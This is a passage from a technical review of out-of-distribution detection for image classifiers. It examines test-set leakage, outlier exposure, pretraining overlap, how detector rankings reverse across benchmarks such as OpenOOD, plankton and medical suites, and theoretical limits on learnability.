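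Lee and Kang tested this with two linear rules that used each image's distances to all the ID classes. One rule received the distances in class order, and the other received them sorted by size, which hides the class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet-1K, inflation was 8.33 points with the class order and 3.11 points without it. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.83 points with the class order and 6.83 points without it. Inflation was larger with the class order on all 17 networks.

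For linear rules, they also derive a formula for the loss. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the ID average to the average of outlier dataset $t$, and $\theta_t$ the angle between it and the corresponding vector for the other outlier datasets pooled. Lengths and angles are in Mahalanobis units. A rule fitted on dataset $t$ points along $\Delta_t$, and a rule fitted on the others points along the pooled vector. The separation lost by holding out $t$, in standard deviations of the score, is

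$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

There is no loss if all the outlier datasets lie in the same direction from the ID data. The average cosine between these directions was 0.91 for inputs that hide the class and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. With a vector of length 2, the loss would be about 0.2 standard deviations for inputs that hide the class and 1.2 for those that reveal it. Across the ImageNet experiments, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973. The formula assumes that ID data and outliers have the same covariance, so it applies to neural networks only by analogy.

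Fitting on more outlier datasets reduces the inflation but does not eliminate it. On CIFAR-100, inflation for the rule that had access to the class order fell from 25.9 points with one fitting dataset to 16.8 with five.

### Ordinary tuning did little harm

These results don't make all tuning suspect. Researchers usually choose a setting on one validation dataset and then use it for every test. When Lee and Kang chose a single constant this way, the average AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 89.40%, compared with 89.41% when they chose it without using the dataset being tested. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 80.74% and 80.73%.

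The validation images came from OpenImage-O for ImageNet-1K and from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100, and the test outliers included other images from both datasets. The test was therefore not fully held out. This would tend to inflate the results, but there was almost no inflation. The finding covers only one constant and doesn't justify fitting a larger rule on the same validation data.

Leaked test labels can matter more. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examines detectors of anomalous graphs (networks of connected points). Across 12 detectors on three datasets, scores were 4.8 points higher with leaked test labels than under one alternative without them. The gap was 5.0 points when the other class was treated as anomalous.

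### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure goes further than tuning and changes the classifier itself. During training, the classifier learns to label ID images correctly and to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees a sample outlier. With $u$ for the even distribution and $\lambda$ for the weight on outliers, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\left[\text{KL}\left(u \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x')\right)\right]$$

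The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from being equal across classes. Researchers hope that low confidence on the sample outliers will carry over to other kinds of outliers.

In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both the training outliers and the test outliers, which Zhang and colleagues say turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem. They separated the classes in v1.5. For the CIFAR suites, they took the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR. For ImageNet-200, the training outliers are the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K.

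| ID dataset | Near-OOD AUROC, MSP → outlier exposure | Far-OOD AUROC, MSP → outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% → 94.82% | 90.73% → 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% → 88.30% | 77.76% → 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% → 84.84% | 90.13% → 89.02% |

Outlier exposure still helps a lot on CIFAR, but on ImageNet-200 it gains 1.5 points on near outliers and loses 1.1 on far ones. Even on CIFAR-100, the nearest-neighbour detector does better than outlier exposure on the far group, scoring 82.40% without using any outliers.

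Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier exposure helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training outliers. They attribute its high near-OOD score on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Both sets consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, so they share a source even if their classes don't overlap. A classifier could learn to be unsure about any shrunken ImageNet photograph. This shortcut isn't available on ImageNet-200, where the ID images and the training outliers both come from ImageNet-1K. That may partly explain the smaller gain there, although the two suites also differ in image size and subject matter.

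Wang, Vaze and Han give a similar explanation in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. On six older outlier datasets for CIFAR-10, training with 300,000 random images as outliers (outlier exposure) raised the average AUROC of the maximum logit from 94.38% to 98.58%. On their larger benchmarks, which include ImageNet and collections of birds, cars and aircraft, outlier exposure lowered the average from 82.71% to 78.88% when the training outliers were scene photographs from Places, and to 71.51% when they came from YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs.

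To find out why, Wang and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of test outliers among the ID images and the training outliers. The neighbours came from the training outliers on the small benchmarks, but often did not on the large ones. They also measured the distance between each test dataset and the training outliers in two ways, and by both measures detection got worse as the distance grew.

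These are correlations over a small number of datasets, and other differences between the benchmarks could contribute. The averages also hide exceptions. With Places as the training outliers, AUROC rose from 80.28% to 82.42% on the easy half of SSB's ImageNet classes but fell from 88.29% to 79.16% on the easy half of the bird classes. The much larger YFCC-15M did worse than Places, so the choice of training outliers seems to matter more than their number.

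An operator who knows what kind of outliers to expect has good reason to train the detector on similar ones. For example, a food factory that often finds gravel among its almonds should train its detector on pictures of gravel. But when a benchmark's training and test outliers are similar, the score measures how well the detector finds that kind of outlier and can't show how it would handle others.

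### What counts as unseen after pretraining?

Many image classifiers start from a network pretrained on a larger dataset. An outlier's class can then be missing from the classifier's label set but present in the pretraining data. This is the case for ImageNet-OOD whenever the network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, because ImageNet-OOD's images come from that dataset.

Exposure to the outlier classes in pretraining could help or hurt detection. A network that has learned what violas look like may separate them from violins, which makes violas easier to detect as outliers. But the network may also respond to violas as it does to any familiar object, so that nothing in its output marks them as unusual.

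*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) finds evidence that training on data like the test outliers helps. In its tests of MSP with many networks on ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was much higher for the best models pretrained on ImageNet-21K than for similar models with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-1K. However, these tests compare existing models, so they don't separate the effect of having seen the outliers from the other benefits of varied training data.

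*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) finds that pretraining on larger datasets, including ImageNet-21K, hurt detection at higher severity levels but not at low ones, where the outlier classes are easier. The paper's hypothesis was that pretraining would hurt detection because the networks had already seen the outlier classes.

NINCO allows a more direct comparison because some of its classes are in ImageNet-21K and some are not. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most models and detectors did better on the classes in ImageNet-21K. But a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance was the best combination on both groups, and models pretrained on ImageNet-21K were also best on both. Much of the benefit of pretraining therefore seems to extend to classes absent from the pretraining data. Bitterwolf and colleagues advise caution because one group has only nine classes and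 the other has 55, and the classes differ in difficulty.

Results on synthetic images also suggest that overlap isn't the main factor. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) tested vision transformers on NINCO and its unit tests, which are simple synthetic images such as plain colours and noise. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K and scored with the maximum logit accepted almost none of the unit-test images, even though ImageNet-21K has no classes for them.

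More pretraining data isn't always better either. In the same study, CLIP pretraining, which uses image–text pairs from the web, was often at most slightly better than training on ImageNet-1K alone. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP without further training did much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier on far outliers, but results on near outliers were mixed. If having an outlier in the pretraining data were enough to make it detectable, we would expect CLIP to have a clearer advantage on near outliers too.

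For models like CLIP, it is also unclear what the ID data is. *OODBench* (2026) argues that defining outliers by new categories no longer works for vision-language models, because their training data has no fixed list of categories. Choosing very rare categories doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen them. *OODBench* proposes defining outliers relative to what a particular model has learned.

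This makes sense if the aim is to find a model's blind spots. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) looks for them in 37 vision-language models and variants, using images of 91 concepts from web searches and image generators, and finds widespread recognition failures. But these failures don't show whether a detector would flag the concepts as outliers. Scores for different models also can't be compared if each model has its own set of outliers.

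The older definition still works when the task supplies a list of labels. A system that sorts ImageNet's 1,000 classes should flag a fried egg whether or not its network saw fried eggs in pretraining. Pretraining on the outlier class is then a fair advantage if the outliers the system meets in deployment will also be things the network has seen, but it is leakage if researchers present the score as evidence about things the network has never seen. Reporting separate scores for outlier classes that were and weren't in the pretraining data, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did, would show the difference. This is easy for a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has a list of classes, and much harder for one trained on text and images from the web.

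## How often does the ranking of detectors change with the benchmark?

The best detector on one benchmark often falls behind on another, even when researchers don't use the test outliers to build the detectors. Tajwar and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a small, controlled comparison. They formed 16 pairs of ID and outlier datasets from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and four other image collections, used a ResNet-34 for every pair, and did no tuning on outliers. The detectors included MSP, the Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, a 2017 refinement of MSP that softens the softmax with a temperature and slightly alters each image before scoring it.

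The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN by AUROC on 12 of the 16 pairs. When Tajwar and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the ID data, it beat ODIN on only 3. They attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. A ResNet-34 has 512 features, so the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, while a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is only 5,000 images. Tuning both detectors on outliers made the drop smaller, from 11 wins on the full data to 6 on the reduced data.

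Even 12 wins out of 16 is weak evidence that a detector is better in general. If the pairs were independent, two equally good detectors would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, but these pairs are not independent because they share only three ID datasets.

Tajwar and colleagues also built two two-dimensional toy datasets to show that neither kind of detector is necessarily better. On each dataset, a linear classifier and a nearest-point classifier both label all the ID test points correctly.

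- In one dataset, the outliers lie far from the ID points and far from the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident further from the boundary, so MSP rates every outlier as more familiar than every ID point and has an AUROC of 0%. The distance to the nearest training point gives 100%.
- In the other dataset, the outliers lie close to the boundary, where the classifier is unsure, and MSP scores 100%. But a few stray ID points lie near the outliers, so the distance score drops to 32.5%.

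### Counting the reversals

Zhang and colleagues tested many more detectors for OpenOOD v1.5 and found that none ranked first on every suite. Their results also let us count how often two detectors swap order between benchmarks. Nineteen post-hoc detectors, which work on a classifier that is already trained, have scores on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, so there are 171 pairs to compare.

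The table shows how many pairs of detectors change order between two groups of outliers. A reversal is clear if each detector leads by at least two AUROC points on one of the groups.

| Groups compared | Pairs that change order | Clear reversals |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 near and ImageNet-1K near | 69 (40%) | 31 (18%) |
| ImageNet-1K near and ImageNet-1K far | 63 (37%) | 26 (15%) |
| ImageNet-200 near and ImageNet-1K near | 27 (16%) | 0 |

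If two rankings were unrelated, about half of the pairs would change order, so 40% is a lot.

The comparison within ImageNet-1K is the most informative because the ID images and the trained ResNet-50 stay the same. Changing only the outliers reverses the order of more than a third of the pairs. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K share their outlier datasets but differ in the number of classes and in the network. Only 16% of the pairs change order between them, and none of them clearly. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K differ in ID data, outliers and network, so no single difference explains the 40% of pairs that change order.

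These percentages depend on which detectors are included. Several of the 19 are closely related, such as the energy score and the maximum logit, and such detectors can easily swap ranks without it mattering much. The clear reversals therefore deserve more attention.

Many of the clear reversals within ImageNet-1K involve the nearest-neighbour detector and ViM. The nearest-neighbour detector beats MSP on far outliers (90.18% against 85.23%) but loses on near ones (71.10% against 76.02%). ViM shows the same pattern, scoring 92.68% on far outliers and 72.08% on near ones. Both detectors beat MSP on the far groups of all four v1.5 suites, so their advantage there looks fairly dependable. ViM beats MSP on near outliers only when CIFAR-10 is the ID data.

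ASH has the best score of any post-hoc detector on both ImageNet-1K groups, but on CIFAR-10's near outliers it scores 13 points below MSP. Some methods that change how the classifier is trained rank higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-1K. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how an image has been rotated, scores 92.68% on CIFAR-10's near outliers, ahead of every post-hoc detector. On ImageNet-1K's near outliers it scores 76.52%, behind ASH's 78.17%.

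### Picking a suite to suit the detector

Rankings reverse often enough that researchers can make a new detector look better or worse by choosing the tests. The figures below are AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5, with the detector's score first and MSP's second.

| Detector | A test to include | Scores | A test to leave out | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | ImageNet-1K far | 90.18% vs 85.23% | ImageNet-1K near | 71.10% vs 76.02% |
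| ViM | ImageNet-1K far | 92.68% vs 85.23% | CIFAR-100 near | 74.98% vs 80.27% |
| ASH | ImageNet-1K far | 95.74% vs 85.23% | CIFAR-10 near | 75.27% vs 88.03% |
| GradNorm | ImageNet-1K far | 90.25% vs 85.23% | CIFAR-10 far | 57.55% vs 90.73% |

Researchers who tested only on ImageNet-1K's far outliers could correctly report that any of these four detectors beats the baseline by 5 to 11 points.

This need not be deliberate, since an author who develops a method on a few datasets will naturally keep the ideas that work on them. Zhang and colleagues looked at the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. They also note that most outlier datasets in the literature belong in their far group, where the newer detectors have the clearest lead over MSP.

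### Reversals with the same outliers

Some reversals are unrelated to the choice of outlier dataset. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) changed small details of an experiment and ranked seven detectors each time. They used ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and MobileNets trained on CIFAR-100. The outliers were SVHN's house numbers or the CIFAR dataset the network wasn't trained on.

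Szyc and colleagues drew 10,000 images from each outlier dataset 100 times to test whether the sample of images affects the ranking. In their supplement, the detectors' order by AUROC was identical in all 100 draws on three of the four dataset pairs. On the fourth, only the bottom two detectors swapped places.

Retraining the classifier had a much larger effect. Szyc and colleagues pooled each ID dataset's training and test images and re-split them in ten ways. Separately, they trained ten classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights. The table shows the AUROC gap, in points, between the best and worst runs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

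| What varied | Nearest neighbour on SVHN | Nearest neighbour on CIFAR-100 | Energy on SVHN | Energy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of outlier images | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Train-test split | 11.7 | 13.1 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| Random seed | 50.0 | 24.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

The classifiers were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points across both splits and seeds. But with house numbers as the outliers, the nearest-neighbour detector came first with one seed and last with another. Four detectors came first on at least one of the ten splits. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the Mahalanobis distance ranged from first to last depending on the split.

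The ranking was much steadier on the near outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, energy, the maximum logit and MSP ranked first, second and third for all ten seeds and all ten splits. A single training run may therefore be enough to compare these three on near outliers, but far from enough to rank detectors on house numbers.

The size of the instability also depends on the set-up. When Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times, the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points on near outliers and 0.1 on far ones. Szyc and colleagues suggest that detectors that model the features are unstable because they have too little data for the number of dimensions. Their ResNet has some 2,000 features, and they had about 5,000 images per class. A ResNet-18 has only 512 features, which could explain part of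 the difference, but three runs could also have missed an unlucky seed.

### The choice of network

Larger changes to the network also change how detectors rank. ASH and ReAct are the two best post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, but Zhang and colleagues found that both did much worse on two vision transformers. A relative version of the Mahalanobis distance did much better on the transformers than on the ResNet. The transformers were about five points more accurate as classifiers but were not clearly better for detection.

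A detector's relative performance depends on how the classifier was trained, even when the architecture is fixed. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. They measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The type of outlier (near, far, extreme or synthetic) explained 34%, mostly because some types are harder for every detector, so this share doesn't measure how often the ranking changes. The combination of model and detector explained 21%, which reflects how much the detectors' relative performance varied between models.

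SCALE had the best average rank in that study, but that was only about fifth out of 21 detectors. SCALE, ASH and ReAct did well on the standard ResNet-50, but their results varied a lot on the other models. Krumpl and colleagues think such detectors have become specialised to the standard model, on which researchers usually develop and test them.

The same detector can also score very differently in two studies that use nearly the same model. The detector based on Gram matrices was near the bottom of the ImageNet-1K results in OpenOOD v1.5, with 62% on near outliers and 80% on far ones. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* it was among the best, averaging about 90% over four types of outlier and slightly more on the standard ResNet-50. The two extra types can't fully explain the gap, because even perfect scores on both would bring the v1.5 average to only 85%. Differences in the code or settings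 probably account for the rest.

### How much of this is bad data?

Contaminated outlier datasets could also make detectors appear to change rank. In the audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues, for example, ViM lost its lead over the Mahalanobis distance once they removed the images with in-distribution content.

However, the Mahalanobis distance still outperformed MSP after cleaning and on NINCO. Someone who used only the vision transformer would have reached the same conclusion each time, and might reasonably doubt that rankings are as unstable as they seem.

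But the conclusion doesn't hold for other networks. With the ResNet-50 in OpenOOD v1.5, the Mahalanobis distance scores 21 AUROC points lower than MSP on near outliers and 11 points lower on far ones. The network seems to matter more here than the condition of the datasets.

Contamination can't explain ASH's poor result on CIFAR-10, since Zhang and colleagues had already removed overlapping images from that suite. It may explain some of the reversals between near and far outliers on ImageNet-1K, because SSB-hard, one of the two near datasets, is heavily contaminated. Finding out how many reversals it explains would require rescoring all 19 detectors on a cleaned version of SSB-hard.

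### Plankton and medical images

Most of the evidence so far comes from everyday photographs. Two suites from 2025 test whether the same detectors win on specialised images.

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) tests 22 detectors on underwater images from Daya Bay in China. The ID data are 54 categories of plankton that matter for monitoring, such as jellyfish that can clog a power plant's cooling system. The near outliers are 26 other biological categories. One group of far outliers contains bubbles and particles, and the other contains ordinary datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

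ViM had the highest AUROC on near outliers (96.3%) and on bubbles and particles (97.6%). On the ordinary datasets, the Mahalanobis distance was barely ahead, with 99.98% against 99.97%. Those datasets are too easy to separate the best detectors, but they can still be used to identify weak ones such as ASH, which scored only 74.2%.

The plankton results have one important weakness. Han and colleagues tried up to nine architectures with each detector and reported the result from the one that did best on the test outliers. This probably favors detectors whose performance varies more with the network. Also, ViM's scores on near and far outliers come from different networks, so no single system achieved both.

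*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on three medical suites: microscope images of tissue, video frames from gallbladder surgery, and brain scans. The next table compares average near-OOD AUROC on these suites with the results for plankton and photographs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | ImageNet-1K near | Plankton near | Medical near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 76.0% | 94.4% | 53.2% |
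| Energy | 87.6% | 75.9% | 94.7% | 48.8% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.2% | 91.9% | 57.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 71.1% | 94.9% | 71.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 55.4% | 93.4% | 78.6% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 72.1% | 96.3% | 80.7% |

ViM and the nearest-neighbour detector perform most consistently across benchmarks. Each beats MSP on three of these four near groups but loses to it on ImageNet-1K. ASH ranks first on ImageNet-1K but twelfth of 24 on the medical images, and it does worse than MSP on plankton. The Mahalanobis distance is 21 points behind MSP on ImageNet-1K but 25 points ahead on the medical images.

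The medical result extends beyond these particular detectors. In the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, detectors that use only the network's features average 92% on brain scans, compared with 52% for those that use only its outputs. The gap is 21 points on surgery and 10 on tissue. In some cases, confidence was a very poor guide to whether an image was an outlier. The surgery classifier averaged 79% confidence when it labelled an ID image, rightly or wrongly, as a grasper (a kind of surgical tool), and 94% when it gave that label to robotic instruments from another dataset.

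Gutbrod and colleagues say that ViM comes closest to handling both medical images and photographs. That is fair relative to the other detectors, but ViM's average covers a wide range of scores. On near outliers, it scored 98% for brain scans, 81% for surgery and only 63% for tissue.

### A winner to be careful with

The largest reversal is that of MDSEns, a detector not in the table above, which uses a weighted sum of Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network. It came last of the 19 detectors on ImageNet-1K's near outliers, with an AUROC of 49.7%, but first on the medical near outliers, with 96.1%, 15 points ahead of ViM.

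This doesn't show that MDSEns is the best choice for a hospital. Gutbrod and colleagues chose the layer weights using labelled outliers from the same datasets as the near-OOD test images. They warn that the result may also be misleading because MDSEns separated tissue samples almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory had all changed along with the type of cell, but did much worse when only the type of cell had changed. Its high average therefore depends heavily on changes in appearance.

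The weights also depend heavily on the outliers used to set them. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, fitted them on one outlier dataset at a time. Early layers got the most weight for some tissue datasets, middle layers for some surgery datasets and late layers for ImageNet-1K. Even SSB-hard and NINCO, both near-OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K, led to different weights.

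The proposed alternative, PRISM, joins the features from all the chosen layers before measuring any distance and needs no outliers to fit. In tests on photographs, medical images and industrial images, it had the best average AUROC and the best average rank. These results come from PRISM's inventors, who also helped to build one of the benchmarks, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### What an average rank can offer

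Averaging ranks over many tests limits the influence of any one dataset, but the detector with the best average may still lose often. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) ranks 16 scoring configurations on eight combinations of in-distribution data and outlier group. The best of them, CADRef, has an average rank of 4.0 by AUROC and 3.25 by FPR@95. Further down, the order depends on the metric. ASH has a better average rank than MSP by AUROC (10.4 against 11.3) but a worse one by FPR@95 (12.4 against 9.1).

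Average scores have a similar limitation for detectors built on vision-language models. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), every such detector had an FPR@95 above 80% on at least one of 17 domains. An operator who can collect even a small set of realistic outliers would do better to compare a few candidate detectors on the network that will be deployed, and to hold out some kinds of outlier for the final test.

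## Why does no detector win on every benchmark?

Faulty datasets, leaked outliers and unlucky training runs explain some of the reversals in detector rankings between benchmarks. But rankings could reverse even without these problems, because the best detector depends on the outliers, which nobody has specified in advance.

### The best detector compares two distributions

Suppose ID inputs have the probability density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and outliers have the density $p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the best possible test. Among all tests with the same false alarm rate, the one that catches the most outliers flags an input when the likelihood ratio

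$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

exceeds a threshold. Ranking inputs by this ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

A detector fitted only on ID data can estimate the bottom of this fraction but not the top. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors work roughly this way, since they flag inputs where ID data is sparse. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) argues that the likelihood ratio is the principled test, and that some successful methods already compare two datasets and differ mainly in how they construct the second. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that, with unlimited data, several methods that train on sample outliers become equivalent to a classifier that separates the ID data from those particular outliers.

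If outliers are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs, their density is constant, so the ratio of outlier density to ID density depends only on the ID density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) therefore concludes that flagging inputs with low ID density gives the best possible AUROC in this case. Flagging low-density inputs is thus optimal only under some such assumption about the outliers.

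Which inputs count as rare also depends on how we measure them. Suppose the ID data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that no value is rarer than any other. If we record the square of each value instead, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, and values near 1 are now the rarest. Squaring changes the outlier density by the same factor, so the likelihood ratio stays the same.

### One detector, two kinds of outlier

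A one-dimensional example shows how much the outliers matter. Let the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the outliers follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The detector flags points far from the mean, as the Mahalanobis detector would. The likelihood ratio is

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{s}\exp\left(\frac{x^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{s^2}\right)\right)$$

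If $s$ is greater than 1, the ratio grows with distance from the mean, so the detector ranks inputs in the best possible order. If $s$ is less than 1, the ratio shrinks with distance, and the order is exactly backwards.

To find the AUROC, write an ID point as $Z_1$ and an outlier as $sZ_2$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The outlier gets the more outlying score when $s|Z_2| > |Z_1|$. The ratio of two such variables follows a Cauchy distribution, which gives

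$$\text{AUROC} = P\left(\left|\frac{Z_1}{Z_2}\right| < s\right) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(s)$$

The AUROC is 0.795 for $s = 3$, which is the highest any detector could achieve, but 0.063 for $s = 0.1$, which is the lowest possible. A detector that flags points near the mean would achieve 0.937 on the narrow outliers with $s = 0.1$.

A detector can also flag inputs in both regions, dividing its false alarms between them. The table shows the share of outliers that each of three detectors catches when it flags 5% of ID data.

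| Region flagged | Wide outliers caught ($s = 3$) | Narrow outliers caught ($s = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the mean | 51% | 0% |
| Near the mean | 2% | 47% |
| Both, with half the false alarms each | 46% | 25% |

The third detector works on both kinds of outlier, but for each kind, a detector specialized for it does better. The third detector would also miss almost every outlier in a tight cluster around 1, because neither of its regions extends that far. MSP and a distance score similarly swapped ranks across Tajwar and colleagues' toy datasets.

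Failures like those on narrow outliers have also occurred with real photographs. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) suggests that an input can have a high density and still be unlike anything the distribution normally produces. For example, a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but almost all samples lie about 32 units away. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead blame errors in the models' density estimates. They also prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which outliers are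 relevant.

Testing for typicality also requires an assumption about which property of a point to measure. The origin looks very unusual if we judge points by their distance from it, but ordinary if we judge them by the average of their 1,000 coordinates.

### What if the outliers never overlap with the ID data?

The lemma doesn't rule out a universal winner when no outlier could be an ID input. In that case, a detector that accepted exactly the possible ID inputs would be perfect against all outliers. Building one would still require learning from a finite sample where the ID data ends.

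Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when out-of-distribution detection can be learned. They start with a collection of possible pairs of in-distribution (ID) and outlier distributions. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given more and more ID data, approaches the lowest error its family of classifiers allows on every pair in the collection.

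An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), sets out a condition that learning must satisfy. Let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ be the error of a classifier $h$ on ID data, $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ its error on outliers, and $\alpha$ the share of outliers among the test inputs. For every $\alpha$ below 1, we need

$$\inf_h \left[(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\right] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

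Here $\inf$ means the lowest value that any classifier in the family can reach or approach. The condition requires that the same classifier can achieve low error on both ID data and outliers. If the two distributions are identical, accepting every input gives no ID errors and flagging every input gives no outlier errors, so the right side is zero. But if half the inputs are outliers, every rule is wrong half the time, so the left side is 0.5.

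The task therefore isn't learnable if the collection includes every possible pair. Ruling out overlap still doesn't make it learnable for the usual families of fixed-size neural networks if the number of possible inputs is infinite. A finite sample always leaves gaps, and a gap could contain either outliers or ID data that hasn't appeared yet.

If the number of possible inputs is finite, a large enough network can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs, provided they don't overlap with in-distribution ones. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of CIFAR's size. This guarantee may therefore need far more data than anyone could collect.

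Fang and colleagues show that far-OOD detection is learnable with a suitable family of classifiers if a minimum distance separates the outliers from the ID data. The nearest-neighbour detector is one method that works under some further conditions. They leave open when near-OOD data, which may overlap with the ID data, can be detected. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

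Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are somewhat more optimistic because they use a weaker definition of learnability, under which the amount of data needed may vary between distributions without any common limit. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between ID data and outliers doesn't guarantee learnability, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But a known minimum distance $\tau$ between the two is enough, because a detector can accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example. Such a detector never accepts an outlier, and it covers more of the ID data as the sample grows.

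The guarantee holds only if the operator knows $\tau$, which is an assumption about the outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri give ImageNet and ImageNet-O as an example of this separation, but Bitterwolf and colleagues audited ImageNet-O and found ID objects in a fifth of its images.

These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't predict how often detectors will fail on real photographs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. If different detectors rely on different properties, that would also help explain why their rankings change between benchmarks.

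### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues) makes a similar argument about detectors built on trained classifiers. Feature-based detectors measure how unusual an input's features are, and logit-based detectors measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Neither is the same as measuring whether the input came from a different distribution.

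Their simplest example is a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of its test images correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs as outliers with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely.

To see how common this is, Li and colleagues used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. For each outlier dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that had access to both ID and outlier features, and tested it on held-out images. They then divided the Mahalanobis detector's error into parts:

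- **Indistinguishable features.** The oracle's own error, one minus its AUROC, represents outliers whose features look like those of ID images.
- **Irrelevant features.** The network may have features that separate the outliers, but the Mahalanobis distance also includes many that don't help. Li and colleagues estimated this part by using ID and outlier features together to find a small set of useful directions, then measuring the distance along those directions only.

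Selecting directions this way raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

Irrelevant directions can make the Mahalanobis distance much worse at detecting outliers. Suppose ID features follow independent standard normal distributions, and outliers differ only by a shift of three standard deviations along one direction. Measured along that direction alone, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.97. Adding 99 irrelevant directions lowers it to about 0.67, because random variation in those directions hides most of the shift.

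The useful directions depend on the outliers. For one vision transformer, Li and colleagues chose the best 32 directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD, the hand-checked set from ImageNet's own source. Using these directions improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. ID data alone therefore can't determine which directions a detector should keep.

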